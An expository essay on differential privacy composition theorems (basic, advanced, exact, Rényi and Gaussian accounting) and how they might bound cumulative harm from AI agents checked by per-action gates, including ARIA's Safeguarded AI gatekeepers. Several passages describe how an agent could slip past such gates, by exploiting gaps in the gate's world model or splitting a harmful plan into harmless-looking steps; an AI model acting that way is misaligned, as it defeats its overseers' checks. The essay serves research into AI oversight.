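# Differential privacy composition theorems as a model for cumulative risk budgets

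## What differential privacy measures, and why approving actions one by one is not enough

Differential privacy is a mathematical standard for publishing statistics about a group of people while limiting what the publication reveals about any one of them. Computer scientists introduced it in 2006, and Apple, Google, Meta and the US Census Bureau have adopted it. Its composition theorems give an upper bound on the total privacy a person loses when an organisation publishes many statistics, each safe enough on its own. These theorems are the best-developed theory of a risk that builds up over many small operations, so some people working on AI safety want to use them.

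An AI agent is a system that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as running code, sending messages or moving money. One way to keep an agent safe is to use a gate, a check outside the AI system that approves or refuses each action before it takes effect. Suppose the gate refuses any action whose chance of causing serious harm is above one in 10,000. If an agent takes 10,000 actions, each just inside the limit and each an independent risk, the chance of at least one serious harm is about 63%. The total risk gets this high even though the gate judges every action correctly, because it doesn't add up the risks across actions.

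### Harmless answers that add up

People who publish statistics met this problem first. Their version of the gate is a custodian who answers questions about large groups and refuses questions about individuals. *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (Dwork and Roth, 2013) describes the standard attack on such a custodian. Someone who knows that Mr. X is in a medical database asks how many people in it have the sickle cell trait, then how many people not named X have it. If the answers are 300 and 299, Mr. X has the trait. Both questions concern large groups, and either answer alone reveals almost nothing about him.

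Dwork and Roth see two problems with reading the history of questions and refusing any that would complete such a pair. A refusal can itself reveal the secret. Detecting the dangerous pairs can also take an infeasible amount of computation, and if the language for asking questions is rich enough, there may be no algorithm that can do it. The second problem is a reason to doubt that a gate can simply scan an agent's log for bad combinations.

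The attack works even if the attacker can't choose the questions. Fioretto, Van Hentenryck and Ziani (2024), in *Differential Privacy*, imagine a firm that announces an average salary of $500,000 across its 25 employees, hires a man named Rick, and updates the average to $505,000. Multiplying each average by the number of employees gives the total payroll before and after the hire, and the difference is Rick's salary, $630,000.

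A stricter test on each release doesn't fix this either. Under k-anonymity, a standard from 1998, every record in a published table must share its identifying details (postcode area and age band, for example) with at least k − 1 other records. Fioretto and colleagues give an example of two tables of credit scores, one for state employees and one for a company's customers, that both pass with k = 4. Marcia is in both. Her group of four has scores of 650, 590, 597 and 613 in the first table, and 815, 613, 376 and 727 in the second. Only 613 appears in both groups, so comparing the tables reveals Marcia's score even though each table passed the test.

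Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim showed in 2003 that an attacker can reconstruct most of a database from enough slightly inaccurate answers. Suppose the database holds one secret bit, a 0 or a 1, for each person. The attacker may ask how many people in any chosen subset have a 1, and the custodian gives answers that are off by at most E. With unlimited time, the attacker can ask about every subset and then find a candidate database whose counts are all within E of the answers. Consider the subset of people who have a 1 in the candidate but a 0 in reality. Its true count is zero, and its count in the candidate is the size of the subset. The custodian's answer is within E of both, so the subset has at most 2E members. The same argument limits the opposite errors to 2E, so the candidate is wrong about at most 4E people. With 10,000 people and answers off by up to 10, the attacker gets at least 99.6%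 of the secrets right.

Nobody can ask about every subset of 10,000 people, but other attacks are feasible. To stop them, the errors must grow at least in proportion to the square root of the number of people, according to *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, 2017), the journal version of the paper that introduced differential privacy. In *Privacy-Preserving Datamining on Vertically Partitioned Databases*, Dwork and Nissim pursued an early solution, which was to keep the number of questions well below the number of people so that much less noise is needed. This limit is already a crude budget, one that counts every question equally. Dwork and Roth call the general lesson the Fundamental Law of Information Recovery: too many answers that are too accurate will destroy privacy "in a spectacular way". The law applies to every method of protection,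 including differential privacy, which can only delay that outcome.

### The definition

Two datasets are neighbours if one of them contains exactly one more person's data than the other and they are otherwise the same. (Some authors let one person's record change instead, which can alter epsilon by a factor of two.) A mechanism is a randomised procedure that takes a dataset and releases an output. Dwork and colleagues call a mechanism M ε-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbours x and x′ and every set S of possible outputs,

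Pr(M(x) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × Pr(M(x′) ∈ S).

Choosing epsilon is a policy decision. One person's presence can make any output at most about 1.11 times as likely at ε = 0.1, and at most about 2.7 times as likely at ε = 1. The inequality holds for every pair of neighbours x and x′ in either order, so one person's presence also can't make an output less likely by more than the same factor. A mechanism without randomness satisfies the inequality only if its output doesn't depend on the data.

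The privacy loss of a particular output t is the logarithm of how much more likely t is with the person's data than without it:

L(t) = ln( Pr(M(x) = t) / Pr(M(x′) = t) ).

For outputs on a continuous scale, probability densities replace probabilities. Since the mechanism picks t at random, L is a random variable, and ε-differential privacy means that L always stays between −ε and ε. After seeing the output, an observer should multiply their prior odds that Mr. X was in the data by e^L. The loss is defined as a logarithm so that losses add when separate mechanisms use independent noise, because their likelihood ratios multiply.

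A looser version, (ε, δ)-differential privacy, adds a small number δ (delta) to the right-hand side of the inequality. It holds if, for every pair of neighbours, the loss exceeds ε with probability at most δ. The definition doesn't limit how large the loss can be in those cases. Dwork and colleagues illustrate the danger with a mechanism that publishes each person's complete record with some small probability. Any one person's record will very probably stay private, but once the probability of publication reaches one over the number of people, the mechanism exposes at least one person on average each time it runs. So δ has to be much smaller than one over the number of people.

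The definition also excludes some outcomes that many people would call privacy harms. Suppose a medical study finds that smoking causes cancer, and an insurer raises a smoker's premiums. Dwork and Roth do not count this as a loss of privacy, because the study would have reached the same conclusion without that smoker's data. Differential privacy measures only the difference that one person's participation makes, not all the harm that follows from a study.

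### Three ways to add noise

Suppose 300 of 1,000 people have the trait and ε = ln 3, or about 1.1. One person's data can then change the probability of any output by a factor of at most three.

Randomised response is an old method for surveys on embarrassing subjects. Each person gives the true answer with probability e^ε/(e^ε + 1), here three quarters, and the false one otherwise, so nobody has to trust the survey-taker with their true answer. A "yes" is three times as likely from someone with the trait as from someone without it, so the loss is always exactly ln 3 or −ln 3. If 300 of 1,000 people have the trait, the expected number of yeses is 400, with 225 from people who have it and 175 from people who don't. The survey-taker can work back from 400 yeses to the correct total of 300, with a standard error of about 27.

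A trusted curator who holds the true answers can add far less noise. The Laplace mechanism computes the true count and adds random noise whose density falls off exponentially on both sides of zero. The curator sets the scale of the noise to the sensitivity of the question (the most that one person can change the answer, which for a count is 1) divided by ε. Here the standard deviation is about 1.3 people. The true count is 300 with Mr. X and would be 299 without him. Any released value of 300 or more is exactly three times as likely with him as without him, and any value of 299 or less is a third as likely. With Mr. X in the data, the released value is 300 or more with probability one half and 299 or less with probability one sixth. In the remaining third of cases, it lies between 299 and 300, and the loss lies between those two extremes.

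The Gaussian mechanism adds noise from the bell curve instead. The loss on a count is then also bell-shaped, with mean 1/(2σ²) and standard deviation 1/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. The loss has no upper limit, so the mechanism can't satisfy pure ε-differential privacy at any noise level. At σ = 4 the loss averages about 0.03, with a standard deviation of 0.25, and it exceeds ln 3 about once in 100,000 releases, which gives (1.1, 0.00001)-differential privacy. For a single count, this takes three times the noise of Laplace and gives a weaker guarantee. But the typical loss is far below ln 3, which helps when there are many releases to account for.

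### What can be charged, and when

Noise makes the privacy loss from each answer finite and known, but the losses still accumulate. Someone who gets 1,000 separately randomised Laplace answers to the same count can average them, which shrinks the error from 1.3 people to about 0.04, small enough to tell 300 from 299. The curator therefore needs a budget, which is a limit on total loss fixed in advance, and a ledger, which is a running record of the loss from each release. In the simplest scheme that Dwork and colleagues give, the curator adds up the epsilons and stops at the first question that would take the sum over the limit.

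The ledger is trustworthy because nothing done to an output afterwards can increase the privacy loss. Suppose someone applies a function g to the output of M. The event that g gives a result in some set S is the same as the event that M's output was one of the values that g sends into S, and the inequality already covers that event. If g uses randomness of its own, the argument holds for each fixed set of coin flips, and averaging over the flips preserves the inequality. As long as nobody goes back to the original data, the loss recorded at release is final, regardless of the analyst's skill, computing power, or later access to other databases.

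### Gatekeepers for AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) contains the most detailed proposal for a quantitative gate. The scheme has three parts: a world model, which is a mathematical description of how an AI system affects its surroundings; a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which checks the system against the specification, relative to the world model. The verifier may produce a proof or only a probability. The paper ranks verifiers on a scale from 0 to 10, with a sound upper bound on the probability of failure at level 9. A ledger would need an upper bound of this kind to subtract from the risk budget.

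The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set out to build this. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the programme's original thesis, calls an AI that proves another AI system stays within its specification a "gatekeeper". The proof might cover the whole system before deployment, or a fast verifier might check actions or plans at run time, with a more cautious backup policy taking over when verification fails. One sample specification bounds the chance that the AI injures somebody who would have been unhurt if it had done nothing. This compares outcomes with and without the AI's actions, much as differential privacy compares outcomes with and without one person's data.

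The programme originally hoped to build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through gatekeepers. In November 2025 it dropped its machine-learning track because, according to ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), frontier models were improving so fast that many of the abilities the track was meant to develop would probably arrive anyway. In the revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann moves £18m from machine learning to verification tools and considers a timely international consensus on gatekeepers less likely than before. The programme now aims to make society more resilient by enabling fleets of AI agents to produce formally verified software. Cybersecurity comes first, with eight projects sharing £22m, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme page. The programme has kept its sample specification, which is still a bound on harm relative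 to doing nothing.

A gatekeeper that checks one action at a time has the full adding-up problem, unless its specification accounts for what the agent has already done. A proof that covers all n steps of a task already includes the accumulated risk, at least inside the world model. But the model may be wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues point out in a footnote that if it is wrong with probability at most p at each step, the proof supports a confidence of only (1 − p)^n that the system will meet its specification in the real world. With p at one in 10,000 and 10,000 steps, that is about 37%.

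A gate could subtract each approved action's chance of harm from a fixed budget and refuse further actions when the budget runs out. This would be less reliable than a privacy budget, because a privacy curator generates the noise and therefore knows the bound on the loss, whatever the data and whoever is asking. A gate can only estimate the chance of harm from a model of the world, and the agent may be good at finding the places where that model is wrong. The amount subtracted may also need to change later, since an agent that saves a harmless-looking file at step 3 can run it at step 40. What must be true of a risk for such a budget to cap it?

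## Basic and advanced composition, and what each becomes for harm

To cap total risk, a budget needs a way to turn limits on single operations into a limit on all of them together. Basic composition does this by adding up the epsilons, and it applies to harm almost unchanged. Advanced composition, from 2010, uses the fact that privacy losses are often negative to prove a better bound, which grows roughly with the square root of the number of queries. This mostly doesn't carry over to harm, because harms are never negative.

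### Basic composition

Suppose a curator runs two mechanisms on the same data with separate noise. M₁ is ε₁-differentially private and M₂ is ε₂-differentially private. Write x for the dataset with Mr. X in it and x′ for the dataset without him. Because the noise is separate, the probability of seeing outputs t₁ and t₂ together is the product of their probabilities, under x and under x′ alike. So the likelihood ratio is a product too:

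Pr(t₁, t₂ under x) / Pr(t₁, t₂ under x′) = [Pr(M₁(x) = t₁) / Pr(M₁(x′) = t₁)] × [Pr(M₂(x) = t₂) / Pr(M₂(x′) = t₂)].

The two factors are at most e^ε₁ and e^ε₂, so the whole ratio is at most e^(ε₁ + ε₂). In logarithms, the privacy losses add. Basic composition repeats this step for each additional mechanism, so k mechanisms with the same epsilon are together kε-differentially private.

A real analyst reads the first answer before choosing the second question. M₂ then depends on t₁, and the two losses are no longer independent. They still add, and Smith (2025), in *Lecture 10*, explains why. The probability of the pair is now the probability of t₁ times the probability of t₂ given t₁. In the ratio for the second step, the numerator and the denominator both condition on the same t₁, so both describe the same mechanism, namely the one the analyst picks after seeing t₁. Whichever mechanism that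 is, it is ε₂-differentially private, so its ratio is at most e^ε₂. The analyst's method of choosing drops out of the calculation. (It drops out only if the analyst learns about the data through the released outputs alone. Someone who peeks at the raw records before choosing the next question has opened a channel that the ledger doesn't cover.)

*Boosting and Differential Privacy* (Dwork, Rothblum and Vadhan, 2010) models composition as a game. In each of k rounds, an adversary chooses a mechanism and two neighbouring datasets, say one with Mr. X's data and one with junk in its place, and then sees the mechanism's output on one of them. In one version of the game, every output comes from the dataset with Mr. X's data, and in the other, every output comes from the dataset with the junk. Mr. X has privacy if the adversary can hardly tell which version they are playing. The datasets may change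 from round to round, so the result covers a hospital, an employer and a tax office that all hold data on Mr. X but have never been in contact. His privacy losses add up across the three even though nobody is tracking the total.

The analyst can choose the questions along the way, but has to settle the number of questions and the epsilon of each before starting. According to *Privacy Odometers and Filters* (Rogers, Roth and colleagues, 2016), people generally overlooked this restriction. Lifting it requires other tools, called privacy filters and odometers.

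For pure ε-differential privacy, the plain sum of the individual losses is the tightest general bound on the total loss. *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (Steinke, 2022) shows this with the Laplace mechanism. Suppose 1,000 counts are released, each one higher with Mr. X in the data than without him. If all 1,000 noise values are positive, every output is e^ε times as likely with him as without him, and the total loss is 1,000ε. The chance of this is about 1 in 10^301, but a pure guarantee allows no exceptions and so has to cover it. Advanced composition gives a smaller bound because it lets the guarantee fail with some small probability, which means it can ignore events this unlikely.

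### Advanced composition

In randomised response with ε = 0.1, an answer is true with probability 52.5% and has a privacy loss of 0.1. A false answer has a loss of −0.1, because it is evidence for the wrong conclusion. If someone extracts 1,000 such answers about Mr. X, about 525 will be true and 475 false, so the total loss will be around 0.1 × (525 − 475) = 5, with a standard deviation of about 3.2. The limit under basic composition is much higher, at 1,000 × 0.1 = 100.

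This near-cancellation is not special to randomised response. Dwork and colleagues proved in 2010 that the mean loss of every ε-differentially private mechanism is of the order of ε², which for small ε is far less than ε. Steinke's version of the proof gives the constant as well, and it is short. It starts from the average of e^(−L), where L is the loss and the average is over the outputs of M(x). Since e^(−L) is the likelihood ratio turned upside down,

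E[e^(−L)] = Σ Pr(M(x) = t) × Pr(M(x′) = t) / Pr(M(x) = t) = Σ Pr(M(x′) = t) = 1,

with the sums running over all outputs t. The losses can't all be positive, then, or this average would be below 1. In plainer terms, the probabilities under x and the probabilities under x′ both have to sum to one, so if some outputs are likelier with Mr. X, others must be less likely with him.

The other ingredient is Hoeffding's lemma, a standard result about random quantities that stay within a fixed range. For a loss between −ε and ε, and any number s,

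E[e^(sL)] ≤ exp( s × E[L] + s²ε²/2 ).

Put s = −1. The left-hand side is 1, so the exponent on the right can't be negative, and therefore E[L] ≤ ε²/2. With ε = 0.1 the mean loss is at most 0.005, a twentieth of the largest possible loss. (For randomised response the exact mean is 0.004996, so there is almost no slack in the bound.)

We still need to bound how far the total loss rises above its mean. Adaptive choice makes the losses depend on one another, so standard results for sums of independent variables don't apply directly. But the bound on the mean holds at every step, whatever came before it. Subtracting each step's mean loss, given the history so far, from the running total produces a martingale, a process whose expected next value is always its present value. Martingales with bounded steps rarely move far from their starting value, which can be proved using only the lemma above.

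For any positive s, Hoeffding's lemma and the bound on the mean together give E[e^(sL)] ≤ exp(s(s + 1)ε²/2) for a single step, given any history. Peel off the last step, then the one before it, and so on. The factors multiply, and the total loss T over k steps satisfies

E[e^(sT)] ≤ exp( s(s + 1)kε²/2 ).

If T exceeds some threshold ε*, then e^(sT) exceeds e^(sε*). By Markov's inequality, the chance of that is at most exp(s(s + 1)kε²/2 − sε*). The best choice of s makes this exp(−(ε* − kε²/2)² / (2kε²)). Set that equal to a small slack δ′ and solve for the threshold:

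ε* = kε²/2 + ε √(2k ln(1/δ′)).

Under advanced composition, the k mechanisms together are (ε*, δ′)-differentially private. The first term of ε*, the drift, is an upper bound on the average total loss. The second allows for the total loss exceeding its average by chance. It grows with the square root of k because fluctuations above and below the average partly cancel.

The formula of 2010 has kε(e^ε − 1) as its first term, which is about twice as large when ε is small. For 1,000 queries at ε = 0.1 and a slack of one in a million, the fluctuation term is 16.6. The 2010 drift term is 10.5, for a total of about 27. The sharper drift term is 5, for a total of about 21.6. The saving depends a great deal on the number of queries:

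| Queries at ε = 0.1 | Basic composition | 2010 formula | With the sharper mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 10 | 6.3 | 5.8 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 27.1 | 21.6 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 157.7 | 102.6 |

The plain sum is the better bound for up to 30 queries, and a curator can use whichever bound is smaller. At ε = 0.1, the square-root growth lasts until about 11,000 queries, when the drift term overtakes the fluctuation term. After that, the total again grows roughly in proportion to the number of queries, but by 0.005 per query rather than 0.1.

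A total of 21.6 gives no meaningful protection, since a loss of that size could multiply an observer's odds by more than two billion. In practice the curator fixes the total first and then works out the epsilon for each count. Suppose the total is 1 for 1,000 counts, with the same slack as before. Under basic composition each count gets an epsilon of 0.001, which requires Laplace noise with a standard deviation of about 1,400 people. Under advanced composition each gets 0.0059, and the noise falls to about 240 people. The lower noise would allow rough statistics for a town of 20,000, where the higher noise would make them useless.

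When the queries have different epsilons, the sum of their squares replaces kε² in the formula. A query at 0.1 therefore uses as much of the privacy budget as 100 queries at 0.01, where basic composition would count it as ten. Splitting one revealing question into many vague ones thus uses less of the budget. *Fully Adaptive Composition in Differential Privacy* (Whitehouse, Ramdas and colleagues, 2023) showed that the same formula holds, with the same constants, when the analyst also picks each epsilon along the way, as long as the overall budget stays fixed.

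No theorem can improve on the square root by more than a constant factor. Steinke proves that if δ is well below one over the number of people and k is large enough, any method of answering k such queries under (ε, δ)-differential privacy must make errors that grow with √k until the answers are useless. The proof mirrors a real attack, in which someone compares many published averages with one person's data to find out whether that person was in the dataset. It uses only a small part of the definition of differential privacy, so a somewhat different standard of privacy would run into the same limit.

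### The exact bound, and what it costs to compute

The formula above is still an upper bound. Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath found the exact answer in *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (2013). They treat privacy as a guessing game in which an observer tries to tell whether Mr. X is in the data, and work out which combinations of false alarm and missed detection rates the observer can achieve.

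The key step is that randomised response is the worst case. Fix a pair of neighbouring datasets and any ε-differentially private mechanism. Somebody could produce exactly the same distribution of outputs by asking a single yes-or-no question ("is Mr. X in the data?"), randomising the reply as in the survey, and then processing that reply without going back to the data. Processing can't increase the loss. So no sequence of k mechanisms is worse than k rounds of randomised response, whose total loss is easy to describe. If ℓ of the k losses are positive, the total is (2ℓ − k)ε, and ℓ follows a binomial distribution, the one for counting heads in tosses of a biased coin. The k mechanisms are guaranteed to be (ε*, δ*)-differentially private exactly when

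Σ C(k, ℓ) × e^(ℓε) / (1 + e^ε)^k × max(0, 1 − e^(ε* − (2ℓ − k)ε)) ≤ δ*,

where ℓ runs from 0 to k and C(k, ℓ) is the number of ways to choose ℓ of the k rounds. The first two factors are the probability of ℓ positive losses. The last is zero when the total stays within ε*, and otherwise measures how badly it overshoots. For 1,000 queries at 0.1 and a δ* of one in a million, the smallest ε* that works is a little over 19, against 21.6 and 27. Murtagh and Vadhan (2015), in *The Complexity of Computing the Optimal Composition of Differential Privacy*, report typical savings of 30 to 40% over the 2010 formula.

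That is easy to compute when every query has the same epsilon, because there are only k + 1 possible totals. If the epsilons all differ, every subset of the queries can give a different total, and 40 queries have more than a trillion subsets. Murtagh and Vadhan proved that computing the exact answer is then #P-complete, even if every delta is zero. Nobody has an efficient method for #P-complete problems, and most computer scientists expect that none exists.

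The exact answer is hard to compute, but the same paper gives an algorithm that approximates it as closely as desired in a reasonable time. The algorithm's inventors built it into a tool that researchers use to divide a privacy budget among the statistics they want to publish. Curators can gain more by using additional information about the mechanisms. The exact theorem gives the smallest total that can be proved from the mechanisms' epsilons and deltas alone. A curator who also knows that the noise is Gaussian, for example, can prove a smaller total, and Rényi accounting is designed to do this.

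### The union bound

Now replace privacy loss with harm. For each action an agent proposes, the gate works out an allowance, an upper bound on the probability that the action causes serious harm. Call the allowances p₁, p₂, …, p_k. The counterpart of basic composition is the union bound, one of the oldest inequalities in probability:

Pr(at least one serious harm) ≤ p₁ + p₂ + … + p_k.

The probability that at least one action causes harm is at most the sum of the actions' individual probabilities of harm. That sum equals the expected number of harmful actions, whether or not the actions are independent. The number of harmful actions is at least 1 whenever any harm occurs, so its expected value is at least the probability of any harm.

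If each of 1,000 actions has a one in 10,000 chance of causing harm, the bound on the total risk is 10%. If the harms are independent, the exact figure is 1 − 0.9999^1000, or about 9.5%, so proving independence would lower the bound by only about half a percentage point. In general, if the allowances sum to S and each equals the true probability, independence can lower the total by at most S²/2. A budget for serious harm is of little use unless S is small, and then this reduction is negligible.

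Dependence between the risks can make a much bigger difference, but one that is hard to use. If the 1,000 actions can go wrong only through a hidden flaw that makes them all go wrong together, the chance of at least one harm is still one in 10,000. If at most one action can ever go wrong, the chance is exactly 10%. If it's unknown how the risks depend on each other, a gate has to count their full sum against the budget. And because an agent chooses each action based on what happened before, every allowance has to hold given that history, not just on average at the outset.

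The allowances don't have to be equal. Suppose the budget for a job is a 1% chance of serious harm. An operator could reserve one in a million for each of 990 routine actions, which uses about a tenth of the budget, and leave roughly one in 1,100 for each of ten risky ones. A 1% risk uses as much of this budget as 100 risks of 0.01%, whereas advanced composition counts many small losses as less than one large loss of the same total.

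If the number of actions isn't known in advance, equal allowances fail, because any fixed amount eventually exhausts the budget. Shrinking allowances can work, because an infinite series of shrinking numbers can have a finite sum. For example, the i-th action could have an allowance of B/(i(i + 1)), where B is the budget. Since 1/(i(i + 1)) = 1/i − 1/(i + 1), most terms cancel when the allowances are added, and the first n allowances sum to B × (1 − 1/(n + 1)), which is less than B however long the agent runs.

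With B at 1%, the first action may carry a risk of up to 0.5%, the tenth about one in 11,000, and the thousandth about one in 100 million. Other series also work. Halving the allowance each time sums to B too, but it is a bad choice because the allowance is close to zero by the hundredth action. The operator cannot shrink the allowances as slowly as 1/i, because that series has no finite sum.

The scheme is sound but restrictive for an agent that has to do useful work. Suppose a gate can never certify an action's risk of harm as below one in a million. Under the series above, with a 1% budget, it has to refuse every action from the hundredth on. Splitting the same budget into equal portions of one in a million would allow 10,000 actions, but the operator would have to stop there. A finite budget can cover an endless run only if the risk per action falls toward zero, and few real tasks are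 like that.

### Why the square-root saving mostly fails for harm

Unlike basic composition, advanced composition does not carry over to harm. If 1,000 independent actions each have a one in 10,000 chance of causing harm, the chance of at least one harm is 9.5%. If risk instead grew with the square root of the number of actions, as in the privacy formula, the total would equal the risk of about 32 actions, or 0.3%. Using that formula for a harm budget would therefore understate the risk by a factor of about thirty.

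The privacy saving depends on the mean loss being much smaller than the maximum. A loss that can be as large as 0.1 averages at most 0.005, because the output probabilities under each dataset must sum to one, so evidence in one direction has to come with evidence in the other. Harm has no similar constraint. Each action's harm is zero or more, so harmless actions can't offset harmful ones. If an agent deletes a customer's records, 999 uneventful actions afterward don't restore them. The expected total harm is the sum of the expected harms, and it grows in proportion to the number of actions from the first one. Fluctuation around this mean still grows like the square root of the number of actions, but it is added to the mean and can't reduce it.

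Crediting the agent for the good it does could create negative entries, but the ledger would then measure net benefit, and an agent that was helpful for long enough could build up enough credit to cover a disaster. Even with credits, no mathematical identity would force the average entry towards zero.

In privacy theory, δ, rather than ε, is the quantity that behaves like harm. The mechanism that Smith's notes call "name and shame" publishes each person's complete record with a small probability δ. The loss for Mr. X is infinite if his data comes out and zero if it doesn't. Because the loss is never negative, losses from different runs can't cancel. After k runs, the chance that his data has come out at least once is 1 − (1 − δ)^k, or close to kδ.

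When k mechanisms are each (ε, δ)-differentially private, advanced composition shrinks the epsilon part of the total, but the deltas still add up to kδ, plus the slack δ′. Steinke obtains this from the union bound. The exact theorem of Kairouz and colleagues replaces kδ + δ′ with 1 − (1 − δ)^k × (1 − δ′), which is practically the same for small values. The square-root saving therefore doesn't apply to rare catastrophes, which are controlled by making δ tiny at the start and adding up the deltas.

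Part of the saving still applies to one kind of harm, where each loss is limited in size and what matters is the total rather than whether any loss occurred. Suppose an agent handles customer complaints and can pay refunds of up to $100 each, some of them by mistake. Suppose too that the expected amount paid by mistake is at most $1 per complaint, given everything that has happened so far. In units of $100, each loss is between 0 and 1 and has a conditional mean of at most 0.01.

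Over 1,000 complaints the worst case is 1,000 units, or $100,000. The mean is at most 10 units. The martingale argument works here as it did for privacy, and Hoeffding's lemma for a range of width 1 gives

total ≤ 1,000 × 0.01 + √(1,000 × ln(1/δ′) / 2)

except with probability δ′. For a δ′ of one in a million, the fluctuation term is about 83, so the total stays below about 93 units, or $9,300. That is less than a tenth of the worst case.

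This bound is rather loose because Hoeffding's lemma doesn't use the fact that the mean is small. A quantity between 0 and 1 that averages 0.01 must be near zero most of the time, so it varies far less than its range suggests. For a loss h between 0 and 1, e^(sh) is at most 1 + h(e^s − 1), so the conditional mean of e^(sh) is at most 1 + 0.01(e^s − 1). Multiplying over 1,000 steps and applying Markov's inequality as before, with s around 1.15, lowers the limit to about 31 units, or $3,100, with the same slack of one in a million. The limit includes 10 units of drift and an allowance of 21 for bad luck.

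These numbers are useful for refunds, because an operator can set aside a few thousand dollars instead of the $100,000 that worst-case reasoning would require. They don't help with a harm that nobody can accept even once, because the limit is then less than one event, and whether the agent can meet it depends only on the mean number of events.

The refund example also requires an estimate of the average loss, which differential privacy doesn't need. A curator who proves that no privacy loss exceeds 0.1 has also proved that the mean loss is at most 0.005. A $100 cap on refunds only limits the average mistake to $100, so someone has to estimate the actual average. Any error in that estimate grows with the number of complaints instead of averaging out. If the true mean is $2 instead of $1, the expected total over 1,000 complaints doubles to $2,000. If customers discover a wording that always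 gets a wrongful refund from the agent, the mean rises to $100 and the total reaches its worst case, even though every payment is within the cap.

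## Rényi accounting and other ways to track the whole distribution of loss

A curator who adds the noise knows the full probability distribution of the privacy loss from each release, not just an epsilon and a delta. Since 2016, researchers have developed several ways to use that information to track cumulative loss, converting the result to an epsilon and a delta only at the end. These methods bound the total loss tightly enough to have made private training of neural networks practical.

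### What a single pair leaves out

Suppose a curator releases 100 counts, each with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 10, and wants a total delta of one in a million. The loss from each release has a mean of 0.005 and a standard deviation of 0.1. To use advanced composition, the curator first has to describe each release by one epsilon and one delta. If half of the total delta is divided among the releases, each gets five in a billion, and the smallest epsilon that holds at that delta is about 0.51. Advanced composition then has to cover the case where every loss is as large as 0.51 in either direction, although most losses are within 0.1 of zero. It therefore gives a total epsilon of about 40, when the true figure is about 4.9.

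Mironov (2017), in *Rényi Differential Privacy*, points out that a Gaussian mechanism satisfies a whole curve of (ε, δ) guarantees, and that picking any one point on it, however well chosen, loses information. Each use of advanced composition produces another curve to pick from, so the choices multiply. Dong, Roth and Su (2019), in *Gaussian Differential Privacy*, call this "premature summarization".

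A single epsilon-delta pair also doesn't measure how bad the failures are. Mironov compares two mechanisms that keep the loss within the same epsilon except with the same probability delta. When the first fails, the loss is usually only a little above epsilon, and the person can still plausibly deny being in the data. The second reveals the secret outright when it fails.

### Moments that add

Rényi accounting keeps track of the average of e^(sL), where L is the privacy loss and s is a positive number. A larger s gives more weight to large losses. By convention s is written as α − 1, and α is called the order. Mironov's definition says that a mechanism satisfies Rényi differential privacy of order α with parameter r if, for every pair of neighbours,

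E[e^((α − 1)L)] ≤ e^((α − 1)r),

where the average is over the outputs of M(x). (The smallest such r for a given pair is the Rényi divergence, an older measure of how far apart two probability distributions are.) As α approaches 1, r becomes a bound on the mean loss. As α goes to infinity, it becomes a bound on the largest possible loss, which is pure differential privacy. Since r depends on α, the ledger holds a curve instead of a number. For a count with Gaussian noise the curve is a straight line, r(α) = α/(2σ²).

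At each order, the parameters add, even when an analyst picks the second mechanism after seeing the first one's output. The proof bounds the last step first, as the proof of advanced composition did. For any first output, the factor e^((α − 1)L₂) in e^((α − 1)(L₁ + L₂)) averages at most e^((α − 1)r₂), so the two mechanisms together have parameter r₁ + r₂.

Bun and Steinke (2016), in *Concentrated Differential Privacy*, reduce the curve to one number, ρ (rho), by requiring r(α) ≤ ρα at every order α. The loss then has tails no heavier than those of a bell curve with mean ρ and variance 2ρ. ρ also adds under composition, and a count with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ has ρ = 1/(2σ²). Every ε-differentially private mechanism has a ρ of at most ε²/2, the same bound that the proof of advanced composition used at each step. Under an earlier version of the definition, proposed by Cynthia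 Dwork and Guy Rothblum, processing an output could weaken the guarantee.

To get back to an epsilon and a delta, apply Markov's inequality to e^((α − 1)L):

Pr(L > ε) ≤ e^((α − 1)(r(α) − ε)).

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving gives

ε = r(α) + ln(1/δ)/(α − 1).

This holds at every order, so the curator can try many and report the smallest epsilon. A low order makes the second term large, and a high order makes the first term large. With r(α) = ρα, the best choice is α = 1 + √(ln(1/δ)/ρ), and the formula becomes

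ε = ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ)).

In the example, each of the 100 releases has a ρ of 0.005, so the total is 0.5. With a delta of one in a million, ε = 0.5 + 2√(0.5 × 13.8), or about 5.76, and the best Rényi order is about 6.3. This ε is a seventh of what advanced composition gave.

These definitions rule out the "name and shame" mechanism, because a loss that is infinite with any positive probability makes the average of e^((α − 1)L) infinite at every order above 1. This guarantee is stronger, but it excludes some useful methods. Bun and Steinke show that an accurate histogram over k categories needs a dataset whose size grows with √(log k) under concentrated differential privacy, while under (ε, δ)-differential privacy the size needn't depend on k. They therefore also offer a version that allows a small probability of unlimited loss.

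### The exact answer

Dong and colleagues return to the guessing game in which an observer tries to tell whether Mr. X is in the data. Each rate of false alarms that the observer will accept has a lowest achievable rate of missed detections. The trade-off curve plots one against the other, and a mechanism's guarantee is a curve that no observer can get below. A 1950s theorem of David Blackwell's implies that no other measure of privacy that respects post-processing contains more information than this curve.

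A mechanism satisfies μ-Gaussian differential privacy if telling x from x′ from its output is at least as hard as telling which of two bell curves a single draw came from, when both have standard deviation 1 and one is centred on 0 and the other on μ. Dong and colleagues consider a μ of 0.5 reasonably private and 1 borderline. At 3 there is basically no privacy, because an observer can get both error rates down to about 7%.

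Under composition the squares of the μ's add. A count with Gaussian noise has μ = 1/σ, so each release in the example has a μ of 0.1, and 100 of them have √(100 × 0.01) = 1. Together they reveal exactly as much about Mr. X as one count with noise of standard deviation 1. An observer who accepts 5% false alarms will miss him 74% of the time. The exact conversion is

δ = Φ(−ε/μ + μ/2) − e^ε × Φ(−ε/μ − μ/2),

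where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard bell curve gives a value below z. With μ = 1 and a delta of one in a million, ε is about 4.89.

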